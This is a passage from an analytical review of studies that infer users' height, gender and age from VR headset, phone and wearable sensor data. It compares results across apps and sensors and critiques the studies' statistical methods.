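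The researchers summarised each data stream with more than 100 statistics and compared four types of model. They tested the models on groups of about seven people who were not in the training data, and repeated the test five times. For age, the models classified people as 23 to 30 or 31 to 69. The scores are F1 averaged over both classes, and random guessing would score about 50%.

- For gender, the model scored a little over 70% across all the tasks and 82% when people pointed at the keyboard.
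- For age, it scored about 80% across all the tasks and 90% when people moved the arm by hand while doing sums.

The 82% and 90% are the best results from seven combinations of action and mental workload, and with so few people they are likely to be partly luck. The age model may also have picked up some effects of practice, because younger participants did 40 trials in each condition and older ones did 20. Tricomi and colleagues suggest that doing sums made age easier to infer because older people find it harder to do two things at once.

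These scores depend on eye data as well as head and hand movement. When the researchers trained models on one type of sensor at a time, eye data usually worked best, though controller movement was more useful for estimating age when people moved the arm by hand. Pupils tend to shrink with age, so a model can use a headset's pupil measurements to help estimate age, much as it can use headset position to help estimate height.

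One experiment used augmented reality, which overlays virtual objects on the real world, and collected no eye or controller data. Thirty-four people aged 19 to 29 walked outdoors wearing a Microsoft HoloLens, which recorded only the position and rotation of their heads. The best F1 for gender was 60%, when people walked while doing a second task. The researchers link this to walking speed, since the men walked faster on average. The model did no better than guessing at age, but it had to separate people aged 19 to 24 from people aged 25 to 29, who probably move in much the same way.

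The tasks in the two experiments differed too much to compare the headsets fairly. Still, the results suggest that head movement alone reveals little about gender once height is removed from the data. Identifying individuals was much easier in both experiments. In virtual reality, the models recognised individuals among 30 people with an F1 above 95%.

### What people can tell from an avatar

People in a shared virtual world can make guesses about each other by watching avatars, without analysis software. In *Are You Anonymous?*, Jang, Guridi and colleagues (2023) asked 53 participants to guess personal information about others from movement recorded in virtual reality and shown on avatars with a neutral appearance. Each participant judged gestures, movement through the space, and a combination of the two.

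The participants did no better than chance on most characteristics, except age and whether the person was a native English speaker. Seeing gestures and spatial behaviour together made almost no difference, except for judging who was a native speaker.

Casual observers may therefore learn less from an avatar than the older point-light experiments suggest. But Jang and colleagues tested human judgement, and a model has two advantages over a human viewer. It receives positions as exact numbers, so it can detect a difference of a few centimetres that nobody would notice on an avatar, and it can learn from thousands of recordings of people whose attributes are known.

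### A thousand *Beat Saber* players

The largest study of these attributes uses recordings of *Beat Saber*, an ordinary game in which the player holds two virtual swords and cuts blocks that fly towards them in time with music. The game has no puzzles or characters that could prompt players to reveal something about themselves. *The Unprecedented Risks and Opportunities of Extended Reality Motion Data*, a doctoral dissertation (Nair, 2023), describes the study in detail.

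The researchers surveyed players who had uploaded replays to the BeatLeader leaderboard and received 1,006 responses. They asked about age, sex, education, income, health, clothing and body measurements, among other things. They then downloaded each respondent's 100 most recent replays. Unlike the escape-room players, these people used their own headsets at home, in uncontrolled conditions, and reported their own height.

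The researchers defined 50 attributes from the answers and turned each into a question with two possible answers. They chose the attributes after informal conversations with privacy experts, who considered some obviously inferable (such as height), some likely (such as age) and some merely possible (such as footwear). Using two answers throughout let the researchers apply the same type of model and statistical test to every attribute, but it also made some of the questions easier to answer than they sound.

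For measurements such as height, the researchers usually left out players in a wide band in the middle, so the model had to separate clearly shorter players from clearly taller ones. This is much easier than estimating everyone's height in centimetres. Of the 838 players whose height the study lists, 191 were under 1.70 m, 321 were between 1.70 and 1.79 m, 288 were between 1.80 and 1.89 m, and 38 were 1.90 m or taller. Leaving out just one of the two middle groups would remove at least 34% of the players and create a gap of about 10 cm between the classes.

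The study's age groups start at 18, with 242 players aged 18 to 20, 147 aged 21 to 24, 80 aged 25 to 29, 71 in their thirties, 28 in their forties and 17 aged 50 or over. The age test therefore separated younger adults from older ones, and its result does not show whether a model could recognise a child. For sex, 806 players answered "male", 91 "female" and 82 gave another answer.

### How the model worked

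The researchers compared several types of model and found that a Transformer did best on most attributes. Its input was the first 1,024 readings of each recording, or 21,504 numbers. It processed a recording in four steps:

1. A projection layer converted the 21 values of each reading into 24 new ones, using weights that the network learned in training.
2. A positional encoding added a different pattern of numbers to each reading to mark its place in the sequence. A Transformer processes all readings at once and would otherwise have no information about their order.
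3. Two encoder layers compared every reading with every other one and combined them, a process called attention.
4. An output layer reduced the result to a single number, the score for one of the two answers.

In the attention step, the network computes two short lists of numbers for each reading, called a query and a key. The weight that reading i gives to reading j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

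weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ is the query, kⱼ is the key, d is the length of each list, and the sum in the denominator runs over all 1,024 readings, so the weights add up to 1. The network can learn to give more weight to informative moments. To infer height, for example, it might rely on readings taken while the player stands upright and largely ignore those taken while the player ducks. The researchers therefore did not select moments themselves, such as the wait before a song begins.

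The researchers stopped at 1,024 readings because attention compares every reading with every other, so doubling the length of the recording would quadruple the number of comparisons. At 1,024 readings, there are already about a million (1,024 × 1,024). The researchers found that this length gave the best balance between information and computing time.

The researchers trained a separate model for each attribute. They first set aside 20 players from each class, half for validation and half for the final test. They then drew 10,000 training recordings per class from the remaining players, reusing some recordings where a class was small. For example, at most 71 women remained for training after 20 were set aside.

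The researchers classified each player by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities from that player's recordings, which has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the model gives a player's three recordings probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 for "tall". The product for "tall" is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168, and the product for "short" is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072, so the player is classified as "tall". Nair estimates that the hundred or so recordings per player contain 10 to 30 minutes of movement, so the per-user results require far more data than the 7 to 17 seconds in a single recording.

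### What the model could infer

The results for the three attributes were as follows. With equal classes, random guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute | What the model had to decide | Per-recording accuracy | Per-user accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Shorter or taller, usually without the middle range | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| Age | Younger or older adult | 64.9% | 78.3% |
| Sex | Male or female | 56.5% | 63.0% |

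The result for height is good, but not as good as the escape-room measurements would suggest. If the two classes are 10 cm apart, a cut-off in the middle of the gap is at least 5 cm from every player's height. The escape-room estimates were within 5 cm for 76% of people. If errors are equally likely in either direction, half of the larger errors would be away from the cut-off, so estimates this accurate would put at least 88% of players in the right class. In the *Beat Saber* data, players reported their own heights and set their headsets' floor level themselves. The model also had to learn from examples which of the 21 values was the height of the headset.

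Age is the more surprising result, because adults of different ages do not differ much in height. The model may have inferred age indirectly. Older players might, for example, own different headsets or have spent less time on the game, and both affect the recordings. The researchers acknowledge that many of their results could come from such hidden correlations. These would still be useful to an attacker if they also held among the people being profiled. But a model that infers age from equipment could fail as soon as a new headset became popular.

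The accuracy for sex was only 13 points above chance and well below the 82% that a single cut-off achieved with accurate heights in the earlier example. The small number of women is one likely reason. Poorly chosen model settings are a less likely reason, because the researchers tuned the settings for all 50 models on sex and one other attribute.

Each round of testing included only 20 players, so one person could change that round's per-user accuracy by five points. The researchers reduced this problem by repeating the procedure with new random splits. In a first run, with 830 survey responses and a single round of testing, they obtained 75% accuracy for height, 85% for age and 65% for sex. Age was inferred more accurately than height in that run but less accurately in the later analysis, so it is unclear which is easier to infer from *Beat Saber* replays.

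Nair reports that the models could infer more than 40 attributes. The study's main test was whether a model did better than chance, which is easy to pass with so many recordings. In a single round with 2,000 test recordings, an accuracy of 53% would count as significant at the 1% level, even though it would be almost useless for profiling. The calculation also treats 100 recordings of the same player as independent evidence, which makes weak results look more certain than they are.

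### Why an ordinary game matters more than a trap

The escape room was better than *Beat Saber* for finding out particular facts about players. It detected colour blindness with 100% accuracy, because one puzzle tested for it directly. In the first run of the *Beat Saber* analysis, the model was right about colour blindness for 55% of players, hardly better than guessing, because the game gives players no reason to show whether they can tell red from green.

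To set such a trap, however, an attacker has to design the puzzles, persuade people to install the game and keep them playing long enough to finish. A suspicious reviewer could also find the puzzles in the game. Inference from an ordinary game needs none of this. The game records movement for a legitimate purpose, and the attacker can analyse the recordings later on another computer, where neither the player nor the platform can see the analysis.

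The attacker can also use existing recordings. The dataset of 105,000 headset users mentioned earlier holds 4.7 million recordings from over 50 countries, according to Nair. A player who stops uploading today cannot prevent someone who downloaded a replay last year from analysing it.

The models also need little computing power. Each *Beat Saber* model took an average of 37 minutes to train and test on a single desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, and all 50 took about 31 hours. Collecting the survey answers was harder, but a company with its customers' ages on file would not need them.

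The models in the *Beat Saber* study used only head and hand movement, which even a fellow player can obtain. Many real attackers would have more information. A game developer, for example, might also collect voice, eye data or details of the device, and could add a few puzzles designed to reveal what ordinary play does not. A developer might therefore achieve higher accuracy than the study reported.

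These results may not apply to other games. *Beat Saber* players stand and repeat similar movements for minutes at a time, and people who upload their scores tend to be enthusiasts. The study does not show whether a model would do as well with beginners, or with people who sit down to fly a virtual plane or talk to friends. In 2026, Jarin and colleagues examined part of this question by recording the same 20 people in several kinds of app.

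## How does the risk differ between VR apps and between sensors?

People sit still in some headset apps and swing their arms in others, and apps also read different sensors. To compare apps, Jarin and colleagues recorded the same 20 adults in each of ten consumer apps with all four sensor groups. Differences between the apps' results therefore cannot come from differences between their users.

### The experiment

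The researchers picked ten of the 100 most-played virtual-reality apps on Steam, Valve's games store, leaving out horror and violent games that might distress participants. Each participant used every app twice, first with controllers and then with bare hands, which produced three to four hours of data per person. The body-motion data come from the controller sessions and the hand-joint data from the bare-hand sessions. The researchers did not combine the two.

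The 11 men and nine women were 20 to 40 years old, with a median age of 26, and between 154 and 190 cm tall. All had a background in computer science or electrical engineering. Some of the recordings come from *BehaVR* (2023), an earlier study of identification by several of the same researchers. *BehaVR* lists 13 of the 20 participants as Indian, Chinese or other Asian nationals. Average heights differ between countries, so a model trained on this group might be less accurate for other groups.

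A survey asked participants about 48 attributes. The researchers dropped those on which everyone gave the same answer, such as colour blindness, and those that few people answered, such as the distance between their pupils. For the remaining 29, they trained separate attack models for each attribute and sensor group. The age models only predicted whether someone was under 30. No participant's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and the researchers scored each one-second window separately.

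### Results by app group

Jarin and colleagues sorted the ten apps into seven groups by the movements they require and the emotions they tend to provoke. The table gives results for body motion data, which come from the headset and controllers alone. The gender and age columns show F1 scores. The paper also labels the height results F1, but they are presumably the percentage of estimates within 5 cm, since F1 does not apply to estimates of a quantity.

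| App group | Apps | What users do | Gender | Age | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | *DCS World*, *X-Plane 11* | Sit in a cockpit, hold a control stick, press buttons | 65 | 70 | 44 |
| Interactive navigation | *Job Simulator*, *Tabletop Simulator* | Handle office objects or move chess pieces | 75 | 67 | 52 |
| Knuckle-walking | *Gorilla Tag* | Lean forward and move on their knuckles like a gorilla | 78 | 63 | 69 |
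| Social | *Rec Room*, *VRChat* | Walk around, wave, talk to others | 85 | 68 | 80 |
| Shooting | *No Man's Sky* | Explore a planet and aim a laser gun | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Archery | *Elven Assassin* | Draw a bow and shoot at monsters | 92 | 70 | 90 |
| Rhythm | *Beat Saber* | Cut flying blocks in time with music | 94 | 68 | 100 |

The seven groups rank in the same order for gender and height, except that shooting and archery tie on height.

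Posture explains most of the difference between apps in how well height can be inferred. Flight simulator users sit, so the headset's vertical position depends on the chair and the length of the user's torso. The height model was right 44% of the time for that app, hardly better than the 38% expected from guessing the average height. *Gorilla Tag* players lean forward by varying amounts, so the headset's position only partly reflects their height. In the shooting, archery and rhythm apps, people mostly stand, so the headset is close to their standing eye level.

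The feature rankings support this explanation. Jarin and colleagues ranked features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about an attribute. In the social, shooting, archery and rhythm apps, the maximum height of the headset was among the most important features for gender. The sideways reach of the controllers and the left-right position of the head also ranked high. In social apps, a few head-position features ranked at the top for gender, physical fitness and body-mass index, so an attacker would not need the whole motion stream.

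A different kind of test supports the same conclusion. Kraiem and Davoust (2026), in *Vulnerability of machine learning models for gender recognition in Virtual Reality*, altered recordings from public datasets in more than a hundred ways and checked whether gender classifiers' predictions changed. Coordinated changes to body measurements or to the overall style of movement had the most effect, while small local disturbances had little, so the classifiers probably did not rely mainly on small gestures.

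Jarin and colleagues report gender inference scores of 65, 75 and 78 for the flight, navigation and knuckle-walking apps, which their risk scale classes as moderate or moderately high. In their discussion they describe gender inference in these apps as low, but only scores below 50 count as low on their scale. Sitting down or leaning forward therefore makes gender harder to infer, but does not hide it reliably.

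The lower scores are hard to interpret because the paper does not specify which version of F1 it uses. With 11 men and nine women, a program that always answered "man" would have an F1 of 71% for that answer, but only 35% averaged over both answers. The problem is worse for age, because about 65% of participants were under 30. Always answering "under 30" would give an F1 of 79% for that answer and 39% averaged over both. The age scores of 63% to 70% could therefore reflect moderate skill or no skill.

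The age scores hardly vary between apps, which makes sense because height barely changes between the ages of 20 and 40, so a model gains little information about age when the user stands up. The study had no participants under 18, so it cannot show how well a model would separate children from adults.

### How the *Beat Saber* scores compare

Jarin and colleagues' score of 94 for gender in *Beat Saber* is far above the 63% per-user accuracy that Nair and colleagues reached for sex in the same game. Nair's players set up their own headsets at home, which makes height measurements less accurate, and few of them were women. Jarin and colleagues used one headset model and supervised the sessions. But their group of 20 may also have included few tall women or short men, which would make height seem a better proxy for gender than it is. The lower figure is the better guide to how well strangers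 who play at home can be profiled.

The perfect score for height is also hard to accept. A random forest estimates height by averaging the heights of people in its training data, so its estimate can't exceed the height of the tallest of them. To get within 5 cm for the 190 cm participant, it would need at least one other participant of 185 cm or more, and would have to match nearly every window to people of about that height. It would also have to be accurate for every second in which a player ducked. In the escape-room study, only 76% of estimates were within 5 cm.

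Jarin and colleagues report that 46% to 80% of weight estimates from body motion were within five pounds (2.3 kg), for people who weighed between 57 and 118 kg. These figures are also open to doubt, because people of the same height commonly differ by 10 kg or more, and neither the headset nor the controllers measure girth.

The scores for some of the other attributes may actually reflect gender or height. Those for social-media use rise from 60 in flight simulators and 70 in navigation apps to 90 in archery and rhythm apps, almost exactly the order for gender and height. Standing up has no obvious link to how often someone uses Instagram, so the heavy users among these 20 people probably happened to differ from the others in height or gender. Scores for shooting experience follow nearly the same order and peak in *Beat Saber*, although Jarin and colleagues attribute the high scores to movements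 that resemble shooting.

The differences between apps are still the most convincing part of the study, because the same people used every app. If the sample makes gender or height look too easy to infer, it does so in all of them. The 29-point gap between flight simulators and *Beat Saber* is also large, and posture gives a physical reason for it.

A seated app hides a user's height only if the attacker cannot observe the same user in another app. Jarin and colleagues note that motion data can identify people across different apps. A company whose code runs in both a flight simulator and the rhythm game *Beat Saber* could match a user across the two and take the height estimate from *Beat Saber*.

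### Hands and faces

The next table compares the sensor groups. Each cell gives the range across the seven app groups, with their simple average in brackets. The paper's discussion gives narrower ranges for hands and faces because those ranges leave out some of the apps.

| Sensor group | Gender F1 | Age F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Body motion | 65–94 (83) | 63–70 (68) |
| Hand joints | 61–87 (73) | 63–83 (73) |
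| Facial expression | 65–78 (71) | 65–88 (76) |
| Eye gaze | 55–66 (61) | 39–63 (55) |

Body motion is the best source for inferring gender on average, but not in every app. In flight simulators, body motion scored 65, compared with 75 for hand joints and 78 for facial expression. Men's hands are larger on average, and hand size doesn't depend on whether the user sits or stands. The most important hand features for demographic attributes were joint positions, which partly reflect hand size.

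A determined attacker could probably infer more from the hand data than Jarin and colleagues did. They gave their models 1,820 features per window, five statistics for each of the 364 hand values. None of these features is a distance between two joints, so a decision tree has to estimate a finger's length from separate joint positions, which trees do poorly. An attacker could calculate finger lengths directly and would then need only a few dozen features. With 16 training participants, using fewer features would also make the models less likely to learn accidental patterns.

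Hand scores do not vary with posture the way body-motion scores do. The best gender score was 87, in *Gorilla Tag*, and the worst was 61, in *No Man's Sky*. The paper does not explain that gap, and chance may account for part of it.

The Quest Pro's facial expression values follow the Facial Action Coding System, which psychologists use to describe expressions by their muscle movements, according to *Unimodal and Multimodal Static Facial Expression Recognition for Virtual Reality Users* (2024). Jarin and colleagues found that moving the jaw sideways, sucking in the lips and raising the chin were important features in most app groups. They suggest that older and younger people move this part of the face differently. But only about seven participants were 30 or older, so the habits of two or three people could have produced such a pattern.

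Which expressions were useful also depended on the app. The models drew mainly on movements associated with happiness, surprise or disgust in the social and knuckle-walking apps, and relied more on those associated with fear, anger or disgust in shooting apps. Developers choose what users see, so they could influence which expressions an app records, much as the escape-room puzzles prompted players to reveal particular facts.

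There is little other research to check these results against. Of the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues classified, 28 use eye movements but only one uses facial movement.

The facial data offer a rough check on how noisy the scores are. Expression values contain no measurement of the body, so a model can hardly learn height from them except by inferring gender. Even if it inferred gender perfectly and guessed the average height for that gender, it would be within 5 cm for only about 52% of people, assuming the 7 cm spread used earlier. The reported height scores from facial data range from 30 in knuckle-walking to 68 in archery. If chance can move a score this far, the average two-point difference between hands and faces for gender is not evidence that either reveals gender better.

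In the gaze results, height and weight have the same score in six of the seven app groups, for example 53 for both in flight simulators and 58 for both in navigation apps. Height and weight are different quantities and were estimated with different margins of error, so this agreement is very unlikely unless the table contains a mistake. The scores also imply that gaze predicts a seated user's height better than head position does, which is implausible.

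### What combining sensors adds

An app with permission to track the face can use body motion and facial expression together. Jarin and colleagues tested this combination, then added gaze. They did not try every combination, and they call this part of the study a proof of concept.

| App group | Gender: body | Gender: face | Gender: both | Age: body | Age: face | Age: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
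| Flight simulation | 65 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 71 |
| Interactive navigation | 75 | 72 | 80 | 67 | 78 | 80 |
| Knuckle-walking | 78 | 65 | 81 | 63 | 73 | 74 |
| Social | 85 | 68 | 90 | 68 | 88 | 78 |
| Shooting | 90 | 70 | 91 | 70 | 80 | 84 |
| Archery | 92 | 71 | 86 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Rhythm | 94 | 70 | 90 | 68 | 71 | 80 |

Adding facial data to body motion raised the average age score from 68 to 77. It also raised the gender score in the three apps where posture hides height, by ten points in flight simulators, five in navigation apps and three in *Gorilla Tag*. The gender score fell by six points in archery apps and four in rhythm apps. Extra features can make a model worse when it has so few people to learn from, because it may pick up patterns that do not hold for anyone else.

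Combining the two sensors adds little over using the better one alone. For gender, an attacker who used only the better sensor in each app would average 84.6, compared with 84.7 for both together. For age, the figures are 76.4 and 76.9. This comparison slightly favours the single sensors, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. Still, most of the gain from combining sensors seems to come from replacing a weak sensor with a stronger one, and little from information available only when the model uses both.

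Facial movement reveals little about height, so adding facial data to body-motion data rarely improved height predictions. Scores stayed the same in five of the seven app groups, and rose by one point in *Gorilla Tag* and five in flight simulators.

Adding gaze as a third source also changed little. The average score rose by less than one point for both gender and age, and the largest single increase was four points, for gender in navigation apps. The results for some other attributes look unreliable. For physical fitness, the seven scores for all three sensors together are identical to those for gaze alone and up to 57 points below those for body motion and face, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

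### Is gaze really a weak source?

Research outside consumer apps gives similar results for gender. In *Eye Movements to Natural Images as a Function of Sex and Personality*, Mercer Moss, Baddeley and Canagarajah (2012) tracked the eyes of 52 people as they looked at 80 images. Women tended to look away from objects of interest, usually below them. The researchers could classify a viewer's sex with 64% accuracy from where their eyes rested on a single image from an action or romance film.

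*Predicting Gender via Eye Movements* (Haria, Al Zaidawi and Maneth, 2022) reached 65.2% accuracy with 370 people who looked at pictures of faces. Accuracy varied across many random splits with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so one run could easily have given 61% or 69%, even with 18 times as many participants as Jarin and colleagues had. The F1 scores of 55 to 66 that Jarin and colleagues reported for gender are compatible with a true accuracy somewhat above 60%, although F1 and accuracy are not strictly comparable.

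Better processing can sometimes extract more information. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) studied models that authenticate people by their eye movements. These models turn each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a person's eyes move. The researchers trained simple classifiers to infer gender from the embeddings and reported the best classifier in each case.

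| Gaze dataset | People | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeBase (no headset) | 322 | 77.8% | 57.6% |
| GazeBaseVR | 407 | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| VR Privacy | 96 | 65.8% | 56.9% |

The first model had learned to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person, while the second had learned to pick a person from a fixed list. On GazeBase, the choice of model changed accuracy by 20 points for the same eye movements. On the two headset datasets, even the better model reached only about 66% accuracy.

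Jarin and colleagues' method probably lost some of the information in gaze. The eyes usually settle on about three points a second, so a one-second window contains only a few fixations, and the mean and spread of the eye angles discard their order. The models also had no record of what was on the screen. In the 2012 study, women and men differed in where they looked relative to the objects in an image, which cannot be determined from eye angles alone. A developer knows what their app is displaying and could work out which objects a user looks at, so they might learn more from gaze data than this result suggests.

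The participants' narrow age range matters more for inferring age. *Age-Based Developmental Biomarkers in Eye Movements* analysed data from 46,655 people aged six to 80 and found that eye movements changed quickly in childhood and old age but little between 15 and 25. In middle age, they shifted noticeably about every five or six years. Participants with a median age of 26 are close to the age range in which eye movements change least, so gaze data might identify children or elderly people much more accurately.

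Even a wide range of ages does not make gaze precise. Voss, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Oculomotor indicators of cognitive performance are modulated by neurodegeneration*, tested 204 healthy adults aged 18 to 79 with a tablet camera. Participants followed moving targets, looked quickly towards a target or away from it, and did two other tasks designed to expose how well the eyes work. From these tests, the researchers calculated 199 measures, of which 47 correlated significantly with age. Their best model explained 33% of the variance in age. The participants' ages had a standard deviation of 15 years, so the typical error of the model is

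15 × √(1 − 0.33) ≈ 12.3 years

An estimate that ignored eye movements would have a typical error of 15 years. The researchers also chose the best measures using the same participants, so the error for new people would probably be larger. An ordinary game doesn't include such tests, though a developer could disguise them as targets for the player to follow.

"Eye tracking" in a headset can refer to different kinds of data with quite different risks. Jarin and colleagues used the position and rotation of each eye. Tricomi and colleagues instead used pupil size and eye openness, which often outperformed head and controller movement.

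### When an app asks for one more sensor

An app that already receives head and controller positions may ask for face, hand or eye tracking data as well. How much more the new data would reveal depends mainly on what the app can already infer.

In *Beat Saber*, the headset reveals a standing player's height, and adding facial data did not improve the inference of gender. Refusing face tracking there would do little to hide a player's gender, although it might make age harder to infer. In a flight simulator, where players sit and the headset reveals little about height, adding facial data raised the gender score from 65 to 75. Allowing face tracking therefore reveals more about gender in an app where people sit. Hand tracking may have a similar effect, since it scored 75 in flight simulators, but the study did not test it together with controller or facial data.

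Extra sensors on phones seem to add information too, though less of it. Khan and colleagues compared authentication models that used only touch data with versions that also used an inertial sensor. Adding the inertial sensor raised gender accuracy by 1.6 and 2.8 points in the two models, and age accuracy by 1.5 and 2.0 points. It also made the models better at recognising users, which gives developers a legitimate reason to request access to it.

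Withholding a sensor's data protects an attribute only if the remaining sensors do not reveal it. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch to an unprotected stream. Jarin and colleagues recommend separate controls for each sensor, and alerts when several are active at once. But an alert that only counted active sensors would be misleading, because a standing player who shares only head and controller movement may reveal more about their height and gender than a seated player who also shares face and gaze data.

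## What do phones and wearables reveal about their users?

Phones and watches cannot measure height as directly as a headset does, so a model has to infer height, gender and age from how the person moves. What it can infer depends on whether the person is walking, holding a phone or wearing a sensor all day, and on how detailed the app's data is.

### Walking with a sensor on the body

In *One Small Step for a Man*, Riaz, Vögele and colleagues (2015) tested how well sensor data from a single step can predict a walker's gender, height and age. They strapped inertial sensors to the chest, lower back, right wrist and left ankle of 14 women and 12 men who were taking a posture training course. The participants walked ten metres back and forth at their natural pace, in shoes and barefoot, on concrete and on a soft mat. Software split the recordings into steps at the low points of the vertical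 acceleration and calculated 50 features for each step, such as duration, maximum acceleration and energy. A random forest then used these features to predict gender, height in three classes (divided at 170 and 180 cm) and age in three classes (divided at 40 and 50 years).

The researchers tested the models in two ways. First they shuffled all the steps, so each person's steps appeared in both the training and the test data. Then they trained on 25 people and tested on the one left out, and repeated this for all 26. The table gives the percentage of steps that the models classified correctly.

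| Sensor | Gender: shuffled | Gender: new people | Height: shuffled | Height: new people | Age: shuffled | Age: new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 93 | 85 | 89 | 83 | 89 | 69 |
| Lower back | 92 | 88 | 88 | 84 | 89 | 72 |
| Right wrist | 87 | 79 | 85 | 73 | 84 | 62 |
| Left ankle | 90 | 77 | 87 | 68 | 86 | 64 |

Accuracy for age fell most, by 17 to 22 points, probably because the models had been identifying individuals whose ages were in the training data. Riaz and colleagues attribute the drop to the unequal sizes of the age classes, but the classes were just as unequal in the shuffled test.

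The results for new people are still well above chance. Always choosing the largest class would be right for 54% of people for gender, 38% for height and 42% for age. But all eight people in the shortest class were women, so the height model may partly have detected gender. The models were also poor at estimating exact age and height, with typical errors of 11.5 years and 9.1 cm. Always guessing the group's average would have given errors of about 12.7 years and 10.2 cm.

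More steps from the same walk would hardly have improved the gender predictions, because the model predicted the same gender for 99% of the steps in a walking sequence. *Motion-To-BMI* describes an earlier study of 70 people in which accelerometer data predicted height and weight better than a simple guess, though with room for improvement.

*Wearable Sensor-Based Gait Analysis for Age and Gender Estimation* (Ahad, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger test, a 2019 competition in which ten teams trained models on recordings of 745 visitors to an exhibition in Japan. The visitors, aged 2 to 78, had walked a short course with three sensors on a belt. The teams then had to predict the age and gender of 58 other people from 194 recordings. The organisers did not reveal which way the sensors were facing, and 11 of the 58 people carried them on a backpack.

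The best entry got gender wrong in 47 recordings (24.2%). Always answering "male" would have been wrong in 63 (32.5%), because most of the test group were men. Luck partly explains this improvement, since the entry was the best of 32. The results for age were more convincing. The best entry had an average error of 5.4 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the average age in the training data. However, most of the test group were younger people, and the models generally did worse on older ones.

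The same team won both parts, and its members explain their method in *A Systematic Comparison of Age and Gender Prediction*. Van hamme, Garofalo and colleagues (2019) had to deal with a problem that any attacker faces: a phone can sit in a pocket upside down or sideways, and the same step then produces different numbers on its three axes. They replaced the readings with angles. If v(j) is one reading, a list of three numbers, the method compares it with the readings i places earlier and i places later:

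angle(i, j) = arccos [ (v(j−i) − v(j)) · (v(j+i) − v(j)) / ( |v(j−i) − v(j)| × |v(j+i) − v(j)| ) ]

Mounting the sensor at a different angle rotates all three readings together, so the angle between them stays the same. A type of neural network used for images then processed the angles as a picture. When the team gave raw readings to another type of network, it got gender wrong in 39.7% of recordings and its age estimates were off by 12.3 years on average, both worse than guessing. An attacker can therefore correct for a phone's orientation. None of the teams corrected for the phone's position on the body, which changes the signal in more complicated ways.

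Ruhan, Wahid and colleagues (2025) report much better results from the same exhibition data in *Using Wearable Sensors for Sex Classification and Age Estimation from Walking Patterns*. Their models reached 94% accuracy for sex and an R² of 0.83 for age, meaning the estimates explained 83% of the variation in age. But they cut the walks into three-second windows, each sharing half its readings with the next, and put 6,339 windows in the training set and 2,717 in the test set. This is a 70–30 split to the nearest window, which suggests that they divided the data by window, since a split by person would match that ratio only by coincidence.

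If they did split by window, much of the test data also appeared in the training data. Their best age model would have benefited most, because it finds the most similar training windows and averages their ages. Van hamme and colleagues cite a study of 86 people in which the typical age error was 3.3 years in an ordinary test and 8.2 years in a test on people absent from the training data. The competition results are therefore a better guide to what a model can infer about new users.

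Ruhan and colleagues also found that the average time between steps was 467 milliseconds for males and 433 for females, with a standard deviation of 72 in both groups. By the formula used earlier for height, a single cut-off on step time would correctly classify the sex of about 59% of people, or Φ(34/144), compared with 82% for height. A model that relies on gait has to combine many weak signals like this one.

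Most of these sensors were worn on a belt or strapped to the body, but gender inference is also a concern for a phone in a front trouser pocket. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2019) designed a defence for this case, among others, in *Privacy and Utility Preserving Sensor-Data Transformations*.

### Holding a phone

When people sit or stand still, a phone moves only as much as the hand holding it. Ali (2022), in *Information We Can Extract About a User*, recorded 29 people while they used Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Twitter for one minute. A background app collected data from the phone's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer (which measures the surrounding magnetic field). Ali reduced each of the 112 recordings to 81 statistics and compared seven types of model. The best models correctly identified gender in 98.2% of recordings and age group (out of five, from under 20 to over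 35) in 92.5%.

These figures are probably far too high. Each person supplied about four recordings, and Ali does not mention keeping one person's recordings in the same fold during five-fold cross-validation. Magnetometer readings also depend on the phone's location and direction, so if someone made all their recordings in the same chair, the recordings could look alike for that reason alone.

The models also did badly at telling whether people held the phone in the left hand, the right hand or both, which should have been easier. The best model was correct 43% of the time. Always answering "right hand" would have been correct for 12 of the 29 people, or 41%.

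Ali then applied the gender model to 2,947 recordings from another dataset, in which 30 people walked, climbed stairs, sat, stood or lay down. The model labelled every recording male. Ali had no gender labels to check this against, and the activities differed from those in the training data, but a model that gives everyone the same label is not useful for profiling.

A larger study of 100 people, cited by Ruhan and colleagues, suggests that the way people use a handheld device can reveal their sex. Its method combined accelerometer data with the way people tapped the screen, and inferred sex with 85% accuracy when they sat or stood and 83% when they walked.

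### A week of steps and a day of wrist movement

Fitness apps often store step counts rather than raw sensor readings. In *You Are How You Walk*, Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) tried to use such counts to infer people's gender and whether they were under 55, the median age. The 997 participants, residents of a German city aged 30 to 91, wore a thigh sensor for a week. It counted their steps in every 15-second interval, which gives 40,320 counts per person. The researchers trained models on 80% of the participants and tested them on the rest.

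They measured success by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. For gender, it equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "man" than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the best accuracy in a balanced group is

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

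where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The best models reached an AUC of 0.78 for both age and gender, or about 71% accuracy.

To predict age, the model needed only the highest 15-second count in each hour. This count reflects walking speed, and older people tend to walk more slowly. Predicting gender required more detail. Surma and colleagues divided each week into bouts of activity separated by at least two minutes without a step, classified each bout and averaged the scores. The AUC fell to 0.53 when they combined the bouts by voting instead.

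The scores may be slightly too high because the researchers compared almost 150,000 combinations of features, models and attributes, then retested the most successful ones with five-fold cross-validation on the same 997 people. But they tested each model only on people whose data had not been used to train it.

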